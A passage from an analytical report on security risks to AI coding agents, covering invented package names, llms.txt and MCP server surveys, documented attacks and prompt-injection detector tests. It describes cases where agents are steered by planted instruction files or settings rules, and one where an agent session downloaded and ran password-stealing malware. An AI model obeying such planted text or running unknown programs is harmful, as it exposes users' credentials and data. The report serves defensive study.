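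Churilov's 3.6–5.0% is a share of package mentions, while the 1.9% from Hertz and colleagues is a share of websites, so the two figures don't show that models make more mistakes than manuals. A wrong name in a manual reaches every agent that reads the page, with the vendor's reputation behind it, but the vendor can correct it with one edit. The names that models invent are scattered, with fewer than 5% of those Churilov found coming from all five models, so no single company can correct them.

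One reason to connect an agent to documentation is that looking things up should reduce invention. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* found that coding agents with web search and other checks invented about half as many package names as plain models. Cursor, which used three tool servers to check names as it worked, did best. TrendAI probably overstates the improvement, because it tested the agents only on the ten tasks, out of 100, where plain models had invented the most names. A model's answers vary from run to run, so plain models would have done better on some of those ten in a second attempt. Retrieval also introduced a new kind of error, in which Cursor sometimes found a real package for one programming language in a README or a vendor's documentation and recommended it for another language, where no such package existed.

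An agent that checks only whether a package exists can still accept the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and its classifier flagged 179 of the 823 packages they recommended (21.7%). About half of the 179 didn't exist. The others were on PyPI but had suspicious records, and several were lookalikes of well-known libraries such as Pillow and scikit-image.

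### How an invented name gets into documentation

Published instructions for AI agents can include package names that a language model invented. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found the name of a nonexistent npm package in such instructions in 237 GitHub repositories. *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, by Eriksen, traces the name to a language model. The name spread through skill files, which teach an agent how to do a particular kind of task. People copied these files, and translated one into Japanese, without checking whether the package existed. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package in January 2026, and downloads began, some of them from agents following the files.

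By then the name had become unclaimed, like those Hertz and colleagues looked for. An agent reading one of those files would see an instruction that hundreds of projects seemed to agree on. But their agreement was very weak evidence that the instruction was right, because the projects had copied from one another.

Download counts are weaker evidence of installation than reports sent by the packages themselves. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* summarises an earlier experiment by Bar Lanyado, in which a harmless package under an invented name drew 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated copies of the registry also download packages, however, and a download doesn't show whether anybody installed the package. The packages from Hertz and colleagues reported only installations.

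### What half a million llms.txt files contain

Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of the web, took a much broader sample. For its July 2026 crawl, it requested an llms.txt file from about 5.2 million hosts, chosen at random from those it had recently fetched successfully. It requested llms-full.txt from a smaller sample, and added some hosts that it already knew to have one of the files. Most requests found nothing. Many that appeared to succeed had returned a site's home page or its robots.txt, an older file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. About 11.7% of the llms.txt requests returned a text file, and Common Crawl collected 584,107 non-empty files in total.

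Few of these are recognisably software documentation. The website builder Wix generated 41% of them, mainly for small businesses and organisations, and plugins for search-engine optimisation generated another 22%. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* attributes just 0.47% to platforms that specialise in documentation. The third of files with no recognisable generator certainly include more documentation. Even so, an average over this collection reflects businesses such as restaurants and hairdressers more than the manuals a coding agent reads.

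The files are also less carefully chosen than Howard intended in his proposal. Only a third include a note on any link, and 22.6% contain no links at all. About 2.5% contain a notice that the domain is for sale. Another 1.4%, or roughly 8,400 files, contain text left over from a chat assistant, such as a placeholder where the company's name should be. Publishers who missed a placeholder probably didn't check the package names either.

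Common Crawl also searched for instructions that address the model reading the file, using a list of typical phrases.

| Type of instruction | Files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages | 3,793 | 0.65% |
| Promotion, such as a request to always recommend a product | 102 | 0.02% |
| An apparent attempt to override the model's instructions | 10 | 0.002% |

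Researchers read all ten files in the last row and found real injections in only four. That is four files in 584,107, or about one in 146,000. One of the four was a clearly labelled security test, and the other three were jokes or protests by technically skilled authors. The other six files were false alarms, including a blog that explains how language models work and the manual for a programming library.

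The near absence of injections is reassuring about crude attacks, but the search used a list of phrases and would miss attacks worded differently, and Common Crawl presents its figures as lower bounds. The search also could not have found the problem Hertz and colleagues reported, because an install command with an unclaimed name contains no suspicious phrase, so its results are compatible with their 1.9%. The 102 promotional files are closer to the steering text that Wang and colleagues tested, though most probably promote a local business rather than a software product.

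In narrower surveys, the adoption rate varies with the sample. *What 100 Cybersecurity Vendors Tell AI Agents* (hrbrmstr, 2026) found an llms.txt file at 34 of 100 security companies in September 2026, while eight others blocked the request. In June, *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) found 110 files among 589 web-hosting domains that gave a clear answer. None of the 110 had a signature that would let a reader detect tampering, although the outlet knew of no case of tampering with such a file.

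These counts don't show how many files agents read. Common Crawl cites a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs in which 97% of the llms.txt files had never received a request, so they couldn't have misled anyone. But the remaining 3% may well include the documentation that developers use most, and agents evidently reach some wrong names, through these files or some other way.

### Counting public tool servers

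In Common Crawl's collection of llms.txt files, 44.4% (about 259,000) also point agents to a tool server by including the address of an MCP endpoint. Wix generated 92% of the files that mention MCP, so most of these addresses reflect one company's decision.

Surveys of the servers themselves produce much smaller numbers, which vary with the method. The cyber risk rating company Bitsight reported about 1,000 exposed servers without access controls in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* is based on a scan of the whole internet. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 28,715 candidates from two security search engines and kept those that answered as an MCP server should. For *Exposed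 by Design*, Padilla (2026) combined eleven sources and tested candidates four times in July 2026. None of these methods can detect a server that runs only on a developer's own machine.

Studies of published code include such servers, but they also count programs that nobody uses. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) collected listings from nine registries, and *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) gathered servers offering 90,200 tools. Schipper, in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026), discusses a July 2026 paper about a third collection, MCPZoo.

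| Source | Date | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | April 2026 | Services reachable over the internet | 12,520 |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | Live remote servers | 7,973 |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Live remote servers, over four runs | 640 |
| MCPZoo, as Schipper reports it | July 2026 | Unique servers, of which about 37,000 could run | 64,611 |
| *My Credentials, Please* | October 2026 | Registry listings | 21,097 |
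| *Agent Smith in Action* | November 2026 | Servers with discoverable tools | 10,121 |

The rows don't form a trend, because each measures something different. They also give an abandoned weekend project the same weight as a server with hundreds of thousands of users. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes earlier research in which only 583 of 1,899 open-source servers had at least ten GitHub stars, a low threshold that the researchers used to exclude toy projects. A developer who uses a few well-known documentation servers is therefore working with an unusual subset.

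### What a missing login means

Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of live remote servers offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth, the standard way for a user to log in and grant a program limited access. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from an internal sales system.

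Padilla's headline figure of 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Padilla also left out servers that rejected the test requests, which are the ones most likely to have good access controls. In the one run where Padilla counted servers that required no credentials, 106 of 464 (23%) fell into that group. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes the 91.8% as unauthenticated servers.

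For documentation, a missing login is often harmless. Microsoft's server for its Learn site requires none because the manuals are public, yet a survey of open servers would include it. A missing login is dangerous when it lets outsiders do more than read. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports open servers at several organisations, including some Fortune 500 companies, that allowed outsiders to change or delete data in production systems. Someone with such access to a documentation server could rewrite what every agent receives from it.

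Padilla counted 687 tools that offered command execution to anyone, without a login. Censys had earlier reported 687 services in a category that includes command execution. The match may be a coincidence, but the two figures count different things, so Padilla's should be checked before anyone relies on it.

A login doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. But those 119 were 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey. They could test only servers that let new client programs register automatically, and had to exclude 316 with strict corporate access controls. The result shows that such flaws are common among servers open to outsiders, but it doesn't show that every OAuth server has one.

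### Flaws in server code

Estimates of how many servers have faulty code vary so widely that most mainly reflect the scanner used. Schipper reports that existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers in the MCPZoo collection as risky, and that the researchers who built the collection found these ratings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of 74,101 servers in its lowest risk band.

The choice of denominator can matter just as much. *My Credentials, Please* flagged 2,818 servers for potential vulnerabilities, which is 13.4% of all listings but 65.7% of the 4,292 servers the researchers managed to analyse. The higher figure describes the code they examined more fairly, though it counts warnings rather than confirmed flaws.

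Checking rules out most initial findings. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to scan more than 19,000 open-source repositories and judged 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified to be exploitable. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) kept only 24 of 119 entries in the CVE list that seemed to concern MCP, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. Most of the 24 had high or critical severity. The number is small because the list, in a February 2026 snapshot, includes only flaws that someone had found and reported.

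Padilla tested live servers and confirmed 68 flaws by hand. One flaw, which the maintainer has fixed, was in a server that searches documents, much as a documentation server does. Padilla's software also flagged 47 of the 414 tested servers for tool poisoning. The software relied partly on matching phrases, as Common Crawl's search did, and Padilla calls such counts estimates, so the result doesn't establish that 47 operators were attacking their users. All of these methods look for weaknesses in how a server handles requests, but a server with flawless code and a strict login could still return a manual that names an unclaimed package.

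### Servers that disappear

Padilla found that of 464 servers that answered on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) had stopped answering three days later. Many were probably experiments on free hosting, and a developer's laptop going offline would look the same. A vendor's own documentation server is unlikely to disappear so quickly, but directories and configuration files can keep links to short-lived servers long after the servers are gone.

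OX Security's survey of 15,465 listed servers, described in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), found some on expired domains. If a stranger registers one of these domains, agents that still have the old address will connect to the stranger's server. The listing would look the same as when the original developer wrote it.

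## Recorded attacks and vulnerabilities in tool servers and agent set-up

Published timelines of MCP security incidents often list attacks, accidental exposures and vulnerabilities together. In an attack, a real adversary places something harmful where victims will get it. In an accidental exposure, an operator's mistake makes private data visible to the wrong people. A vulnerability is a flaw that researchers find and report, usually without any known victim. ContextCrush and the Sentry weakness are vulnerabilities, because only researchers are known to have exploited them.

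Download counts are hard to interpret when flawed and malicious programs are grouped together. A flawed program with 400,000 downloads isn't necessarily worse than a malicious one with 1,600, because an attacker only might have been able to exploit the flaw, whereas somebody had already turned the malicious program against its users.

### The postmark-mcp package

The Postmark service sends email for applications. In 2025 its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing a tool server on GitHub to let agents send email through Postmark. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm*, another developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

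The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September 2025. Koi, the security company that found the line, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted them, but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads but left existing copies running.

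The failure lay with the package and its publisher. Postmark had not published its tool server on npm at that point, and its own services were unaffected. The agent used the email tool correctly, and the tool's code made the extra copy, so a model immune to prompt injection would have leaked the same emails.

Nobody has published a count of the victims. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker, but admits that this is guesswork. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of those 300 belonged to a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts all downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, only slightly more than Koi's figure for one week. That total may include harmless earlier versions and automatic copies, so the number of organisations that lost email could be far below 300.

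### Malicious releases under genuine names

A careful user could have learned from Postmark that postmark-mcp wasn't official. Checking whether a package was official would not have protected users of the tool server from Postman, an unrelated company that makes software for testing web services. OSV's database record *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three versions of Postman's own npm package as malicious. They date from the November 2025 wave of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program, or worm, that steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect more packages. The record does not include how many people installed the malicious versions.

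For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a backdoored Claude Code extension under Anthropic's verified account. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected, according to the anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some users probably received the backdoored version without doing anything.

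The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded. It sent the attacker the names of the computer and the user, the email address in the user's Git settings, and the names, but not the values, of environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. It also tried to give the attacker remote access, but this required administrator rights and failed on most machines. As of 2 November, neither company had explained how the attacker published under Anthropic's account. An Anthropic employee said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace and that Anthropic's own systems were intact. If so, the security failure was in the marketplace, and the extension appeared under a "verified" account that somebody else was using.

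Other attackers rely on imitation. k-reel describes an npm worm that spread through look-alike packages, three of which posed as Claude Code.

A database entry alone is not always enough to tell whether a package was part of an attack. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) lists a package that imitated an official MCP server for the Postgres database and, once installed, sent out the computer's name. An attacker might do this to find targets, but Hertz and colleagues' harmless test packages also reported back when installed, and a scanner can't detect the publisher's intentions.

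### The Miasma worm and agent settings

On 3 June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through 57 npm packages and through source code on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes the spread on GitHub. In one case, the worm changed five of a maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds. It used a commit message about updating dependencies, but instead added a 4.3-megabyte program and made small changes to settings that caused developers' tools to run it.

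The settings worked differently across tools. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, can run a command from a project's settings when a session starts, and the editor Visual Studio Code can do so when somebody opens the folder. In all three, the application started the worm without the model deciding to run it. A changed test command also started the worm when anyone ran the project's tests. The worm depended on persuading the model only in Cursor, where a standing rule presented the program as necessary setup.

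A model with better judgement would therefore have blocked only one of these routes. The main failure was in the settings files, which many reviewers skip because they look like personal preferences. Google Cloud warns that such files can steer an agent without containing any exploit code, and that the agent may act on them before a developer reads them.

An earlier security failure had given the attacker write access to the repositories. SafeDep suspects that the worm first got in through stolen access tokens but has not confirmed this. SafeDep found that the attacker had used a real contributor's token in Microsoft's durabletask repository and backdated the change to 2020, apparently to make it less noticeable.

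SafeDep found 123 repositories with the worm's settings. This is a minimum, because GitHub's search covers only each project's main branch. The worm collected passwords and keys for cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uploaded them to public repositories the attacker had created. One account held 236 of these repositories and another held more than 200, so there were many thefts. But the counts don't show how many people lost credentials, or how many of them had opened a project in a coding agent rather than installed an infected package.

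The worm may have infected fewer Microsoft repositories than reported. Fogel (2026) writes in *Your agents answer to Hades*, an analysis of the worm's next version, that the campaign reached 73 of them. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*, Microsoft disabled and later restored 73 repositories. Some of these may have been clean and disabled as a precaution, and SafeDep names only two Microsoft repositories among those it found infected.

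Microsoft's explanations were hard to reconcile. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut the repositories while it investigated a data breach, but in a community discussion a company representative blamed an "internal management issue". Microsoft also notified a small number of customers. OpenSourceMalware argues that the attacker probably still had credentials stolen from durabletask in May. This is plausible because both incidents centred on the same project, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

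### Fake installation guides for Claude Code

In March 2026, Push Security's *InstallFix* described an attack that used counterfeit documentation, unlike the attacks above, which used software or settings. Criminals copied Anthropic's installation page for Claude Code, including its layout and menus, and changed the installation commands. Anyone who pasted the altered command into a terminal installed Amatera, a program that steals saved passwords and login sessions. Other links on some of the pages led to Anthropic's real site, so a victim could fail to notice anything wrong.

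The criminals bought Google advertisements that appeared above the genuine result when people searched for Claude Code. By 16 March they had also copied other pages of its documentation and pages for Google's NotebookLM. Trend Micro found versions for Windows and macOS. A month after Push Security's report, Expel's *InstallFix* called such pages commonplace.

Push Security gives no number of victims. It mentions more than 15,000 views for a separate campaign, but a view does not mean that the viewer installed anything. In that campaign, attackers published malicious instructions on Anthropic's claude.ai domain, where users can share pages they have made. The case shows that strangers can publish instructions on a familiar domain, as they can with llms.txt files on a shared host.

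These guides targeted people, who chose the wrong search result and ran the command themselves. The attack worked because they were mistaken about who had published the guide. An agent that asked Anthropic's documentation server for the same instructions would not have seen the advertisement, which is an advantage of getting documentation from a known server. Agents that search the open web may lack this protection.

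### An agent that ran the malware

One recorded case partly connects a fake guide with an agent. On 23 April 2026, the security company Field Effect detected a theft in progress on a customer's Mac. A Cursor session running Claude Code had downloaded and started AMOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Field Effect believes that the attacker tricked the person operating the agent into having it fetch the program. The download came from a domain already associated with fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code. The download path and temporary file name match those Push Security recorded when it investigated fake installation pages, which suggests that the two attacks used the same criminal toolkit.

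The malware prompted the user for the computer's password, collected the data and uploaded it in two parts of at most 25 megabytes each. Less than two minutes passed between the first download and the upload. The malware then installed a second program to keep the attacker's access. All the malicious commands came from the agent's session and were mixed with its legitimate work, which made them harder to notice.

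Field Effect's account does not include the page or the request that started the session. The operator may have pasted a command from a guide, in which case the agent was carrying out its user's direct instruction. Or the operator may have given the agent a link and asked it to follow the guide, which would make this an attack through documentation the agent read. In either case, the agent ran an unknown program from an unfamiliar domain, and neither the model nor the application stopped it.

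### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's product had stopped a coding agent, Codex, from installing a malicious npm package on a customer's machine. Codex was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidance, but a section near the end contained instructions to add a tool server to the agent's settings and install the package. The product blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, and there was no known damage.

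Forever Security's post says of the customer's file that "nobody knew how it got there", although the post's title claims that attackers are dropping such files into Downloads folders from the web. The researchers showed with their own test page that a website can save an AGENTS.md file to the folder without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) adds that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default but display a notification, while Brave asks first. The file could therefore have come from a website in this way, but the customer could also have downloaded it deliberately, perhaps with other material, without knowing what it contained.

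The instructions pointed Codex to real malware, since the package belonged to a campaign that other security companies had already documented. David notes that the campaign delivers malware to Windows, but the file relied on a macOS feature to run the installation, so it is unclear what the package would have done on this customer's machine. The case is best classed as an attempted attack through an agent instruction file. It is not known who wrote the instructions or how they reached the machine.

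In Forever Security's own tests, Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, mostly with a harmless substitute for the malware. Claude Code changed its settings in about half of the attempts, but those attempts used a file that the researchers had written and that nobody has found on a customer's machine.

The company also estimates that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder. The folder matters because, as anoni.net explains, Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. If the company's customers are businesses, a single employee could be enough for a business to count towards that half. The summary for managers at the top of the same post instead says that about half of customers have employees who run these assistants at all.

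### Asana's accidental exposure

Asana, which makes project management software, launched a tool server in May 2025. In June it discovered a bug in the server that could show one customer's information to another customer's users. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks and notified about 1,000 customers whose data the bug could have exposed.

The failure was in the code that separated one customer from another, and no attacker was involved. Checking who published the server would not have helped, because it was the vendor's own. The same mistake would do less harm in a server that returns only public manuals, although it could still expose developers' search queries, which can reveal what they are working on.

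### Vulnerabilities in connectors, hosting and settings

In July 2025, the security company JFrog reported a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a small program that connects applications supporting only local tool servers to remote ones. A malicious server could exploit the login process to run commands on the user's machine. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, and the program had been downloaded more than 437,000 times before the maintainer fixed it. Someone who had taken over an abandoned server's address could have used the flaw to attack anyone who still connected to that address, before the agent read any documentation.

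Smithery runs tool servers on behalf of their developers. In 2025 the security company GitGuardian found that a flaw in how Smithery prepared these servers exposed a key that controlled more than 3,000 of them. Smithery fixed the flaw within days, and GitGuardian found no evidence that an attacker had used the key. Because the flaw was in the hosting, an attacker with the key could have changed what Smithery was running, and a developer could have read a server's source code without finding anything wrong.

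Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, had a flaw in 2026 because it automatically loaded tool server settings from a file. This record includes no theft through Amazon Q, but Miasma exploited similar automatic behaviour in other coding tools that year.

When an application starts a local tool server, it runs a command from its settings with the user's permissions. In April 2026, OX Security called this a vulnerability in MCP itself, because many products let outsiders influence those settings, and estimated that as many as 200,000 servers were at risk. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, declined to change the protocol, and left it to developers to check what goes into the command.

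Anthropic is right that software that starts a local program has to run some command, and that the immediate fault lies in a product that lets a stranger choose that command. OX's objection still has force, because many developers who build on the same kit can repeat the mistake. Safer defaults in the kit would protect users of products whose makers hadn't considered the risk. The 200,000 figure is an estimate of exposure, not a count of victims.

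OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 marketplaces that list tool servers, and nine accepted it. This is good evidence that developers can't assume a listed server has been inspected. The test doesn't show that attackers have filled these marketplaces with malware, or that developers would have installed OX's server.

### Attacks that came through documentation

The next table covers only the attacks and attempted attacks. Each campaign counts once, however many people it reached.

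| Case | What carried the attack | Did documentation text mislead an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Tool server package | No |
| Postman's tool server | Tool server package | No |
| npm worm with Claude Code look-alikes | Packages | No |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor | Extension | No |
| Miasma | Packages and project settings | No, though a rule in the settings addressed Cursor's agent |
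| Fake Claude Code guides | Counterfeit documentation | No, people followed it |
| Field Effect's case | A trick on the operator | Possibly |
| Forever Security's case | Agent instruction file | No, the file posed as project guidance |

Five of the eight cases came through server code, packages or extensions. One confirmed campaign used documentation text to target people rather than agents. There is no confirmed case of an agent fetching misleading vendor documentation through a tool server and doing harm because of it. Field Effect's case may come close, depending on what the operator gave the agent.

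The table's count may understate the role of documentation because it records how the harmful material arrived, which can differ from how the victim came to choose it. Nobody has published how the users of postmark-mcp found the package, for example. Some may have followed a tutorial, or an agent's suggestion based on one. Similarly, a manual may mention a package name that nobody has claimed, and an attacker may later register malware under it. If an agent reads the manual and installs that malware, databases will probably record the incident as a malicious package.

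### Why missing reports are weak evidence

Investigators can find a malicious package much more easily than a misleading page. A registry numbers each version, security companies scan new releases, and databases such as OSV keep a permanent record. A web page, however, can change back an hour after an agent reads it. The best evidence would then be the agent's saved conversation, if there is one. The agent's actions may look like normal work, as they did in Field Effect's case.

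Forever Security discovered the instruction file only because the package it named was already known to be malicious. If the file had named a new package, there might have been no alert, and nobody would have looked in the Downloads folder. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes installations that Hertz and colleagues caused. These are known only because the researchers published them, whereas a criminal would have kept quiet.

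If each attack through documentation independently has a probability *d* of leading to a public report that correctly identifies the route, the chance that *n* attacks produce no such report is (1 − *d*)^*n*.

| Chance that one attack leads to a correct report | Number of attacks | Chance of no report at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3% |
| 5% | 20 | 36% |
| 5% | 60 | 5% |

Nobody knows the value of *d*. If it is around 5%, the current lack of reports is compatible with 20 attacks but would be surprising after 60. Attacks aren't really independent, because one discovery prompts investigators to look for others, so a large campaign is less likely to stay hidden. Several security companies described the fake Claude Code guides within weeks, but a single altered page aimed at one company's developers could escape notice for much longer.

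## Checking documents and servers before an agent uses them

Because attacks through documentation can go unreported, developers can't rely on warnings from earlier victims. Before an agent reads or installs anything, documentation services can screen text, registries can confirm who publishes a server, and package managers can refuse a package published an hour ago.

### Context7's screening

Anyone can submit a repository or website to Context7, so Upstash has to check what it collects for malicious text. In December 2025, Upstash described its own detection model, which scanned each code snippet before storage and blocked those it flagged "with high confidence". Users could also report bad libraries, and Upstash had updated or disabled hundreds of repositories as a result.

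Context7's description of its checks changed several times in 2026. Early in the year, Shannon's *Quality and Safety in Context7* described two complementary passes, with a separate version for skill files. Context7's *Prompt Injection Detection*, online by May, described a classifier and a filter that ran in sequence, and listed malware detection as coming soon. By June, Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* covered malware and added further checks on suspicious content. According to wording that appeared by late August, Context7 classifies each chunk of text from public sources and does not index those the classifier flags.

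Upstash also softened its claim. In June it said that screening "ensures" documentation is safe for people and agents, but its newer wording is that screening "helps keep" documentation safe. None of these descriptions includes an error rate, a test set or a count of blocked passages, so nobody outside Upstash can tell how much malicious text gets through or how many harmless passages are wrongly removed.

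Screening protects only the text that passes through it. Upstash was already scanning snippets in December 2025, but it sent out library owners' rules without checking them until Noma Security reported ContextCrush in February. Context7 has one advantage over the open web because agents using it read the stored copy that Upstash screened, while a live page can change after it is checked and before an agent visits it.

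### Tests of similar filters

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) independently tested fifteen injection detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from tools. Liu obtained clean text by replaying the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack present. Liu then planted known attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

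The table shows five of the detectors. The false-alarm column uses each detector's default setting. For the other columns, Liu adjusted each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the honest text in that benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
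| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA and almost worst on AgentDojo, where it labeled the message "Password updated" an attack with complete confidence. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. This supports Upstash's decision to tailor a classifier to Context7, but also means that a good score on a general benchmark can't replace a test on documentation.

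Liu did not measure how well the detectors find attacks in manuals. The closest result is the false alarm rate on 7,504 passages from README files, business emails and educational web pages, which ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%. Liu left out two other detectors because they flagged every README passage. The detection rates are somewhat inflated because Liu set the thresholds on the test data and used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the detector.

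*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a much better result for a filter on tool outputs, which missed only 0.47% of AgentDojo's attacks and raised no false alarms. But AgentDojo's tools return things like calendar entries and bank records, where a command addressed to the agent is plainly out of place, while a manual consists mostly of commands.

Filters do much worse on harmless text that resembles an attack. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested them on 2,386 documents about security, many of which quote or discuss attacks. A simple word-pattern classifier wrongly flagged 51.9% of them, and the 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. The same version flagged only 0.3% of Liu's ordinary text. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), combined defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly those with instruction-like language, such as technical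 documentation of system commands. The manual for a sign-in library resembles both kinds of wrongly flagged text, because it contains commands to run and discusses passwords, tokens and attacks.

### A base-rate example

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes on a large collection where attacks are rare. Suppose a share *p* of passages is poisoned, and a filter catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones. The proportion of flagged passages that are poisoned is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

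The next table uses invented numbers for illustration and is not an estimate for Context7. The collection has 1,000,000 passages, 100 of them poisoned. The ordinary filter performs about as well as the best detector did on AgentDojo in Liu's test, and the excellent filter performs far better.

| | Ordinary filter | Excellent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages caught (*t*) | 82% | 99% |
| Honest passages wrongly flagged (*f*) | 1% | 0.1% |
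| Poisoned passages that get through | 18 | 1 |
| Honest passages blocked | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged passages that are poisoned | 0.8% | 9% |

Someone reviewing the ordinary filter's flags by hand would read about 123 passages to find one attack. Real attacks may also be rarer than the example assumes. Common Crawl's 584,107 llms.txt files contained four genuine injections, and at that rate less than 1% of the excellent filter's flags would be correct.

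An operator can block fewer harmless passages by acting only on high-confidence detections, as Upstash did in December 2025, but more attacks then get through. One missed attack in a popular library's documentation can reach thousands of developers. Blocking a harmless passage usually matters little because others cover the same point, but if the passage contains the installation step, the agent may make up a package name from memory. Even a filter that caught every injection would let through a package name that nobody has registered.

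### Verified libraries and approved sources

A team can also decide whose documentation its agents may read. Context7's *Data Privacy* describes settings that switch off types of source, such as websites or llms.txt files, and limit retrieval to chosen libraries or organisations. A team can instead set a minimum quality. Akar's *Context7 is Ready for Enterprise* gives the example of accepting only GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars. An explicit list is stronger because the team itself chooses which publishers to trust.

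Context7 also has a "verified" badge, and a team can exclude every library without one. According to Context7's *Verify Your Library*, a library gets the badge automatically if it has a trust score of at least 9 or is among the 100 most used. An owner can also apply, and gets the badge at once if the library has 250 GitHub stars, a trust score above 7, a place in the top 1% by popularity, or, for websites, links from more than 200 other domains. If the library meets none of these criteria, the owner can fill in a form.

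The badge therefore shows that a library has an established account or an audience, and an attacker can fake some of that. It doesn't show that anyone has checked the text. A library also keeps its badge after it stops meeting the automatic criteria. These limits matter more now that Context7 ranks verified libraries higher in search results. Early in 2026, the badge was only a visual mark.

Reputation scores are more useful against imitation. Upstash describes two entries for Next.js, one from the company that makes it and one from a personal account, that had the same benchmark score and almost the same number of snippets. The personal account described its copy as the most trustworthy. Upstash then began scoring the organisation behind each entry and marking down copies, so the model received a high reputation rating for one source and a low one for the other.

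### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry ties each tool server's name to a publisher. A company must prove that it controls a domain to list a server under it, and a name based on a GitHub account requires control of that account. The registry also checks the package that a listing points to. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires the visible text of a Rust package to include the server's registry name, so a stranger can't simply list someone else's package.

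Verifying publishers' names would have made postmark-mcp easier to recognise as an imitation, because its publisher could not have listed it under Postmark's domain. But the publisher could have listed it truthfully under a personal GitHub account, and the server worked normally for 15 versions. A verified name shows who is responsible for a server, and users still have to decide whether they trust that person.

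The registry's maintainers do little to check the servers themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam when they learn of it but leave servers with security vulnerabilities in place. In an interview with the security company Socket, a maintainer, Antanavicius, said the project had put off source code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until after the first version.

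Model Context Protocol leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and PyPI, and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. This is sensible only if those organisations do the scanning. According to Churilov, neither npm nor PyPI reviews a publisher's first upload. OX Security submitted a test server to eleven marketplaces, and nine accepted it. A server can therefore appear in the official registry, on npm and in a marketplace without anyone having read its code.

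### Signed and pinned tool descriptions

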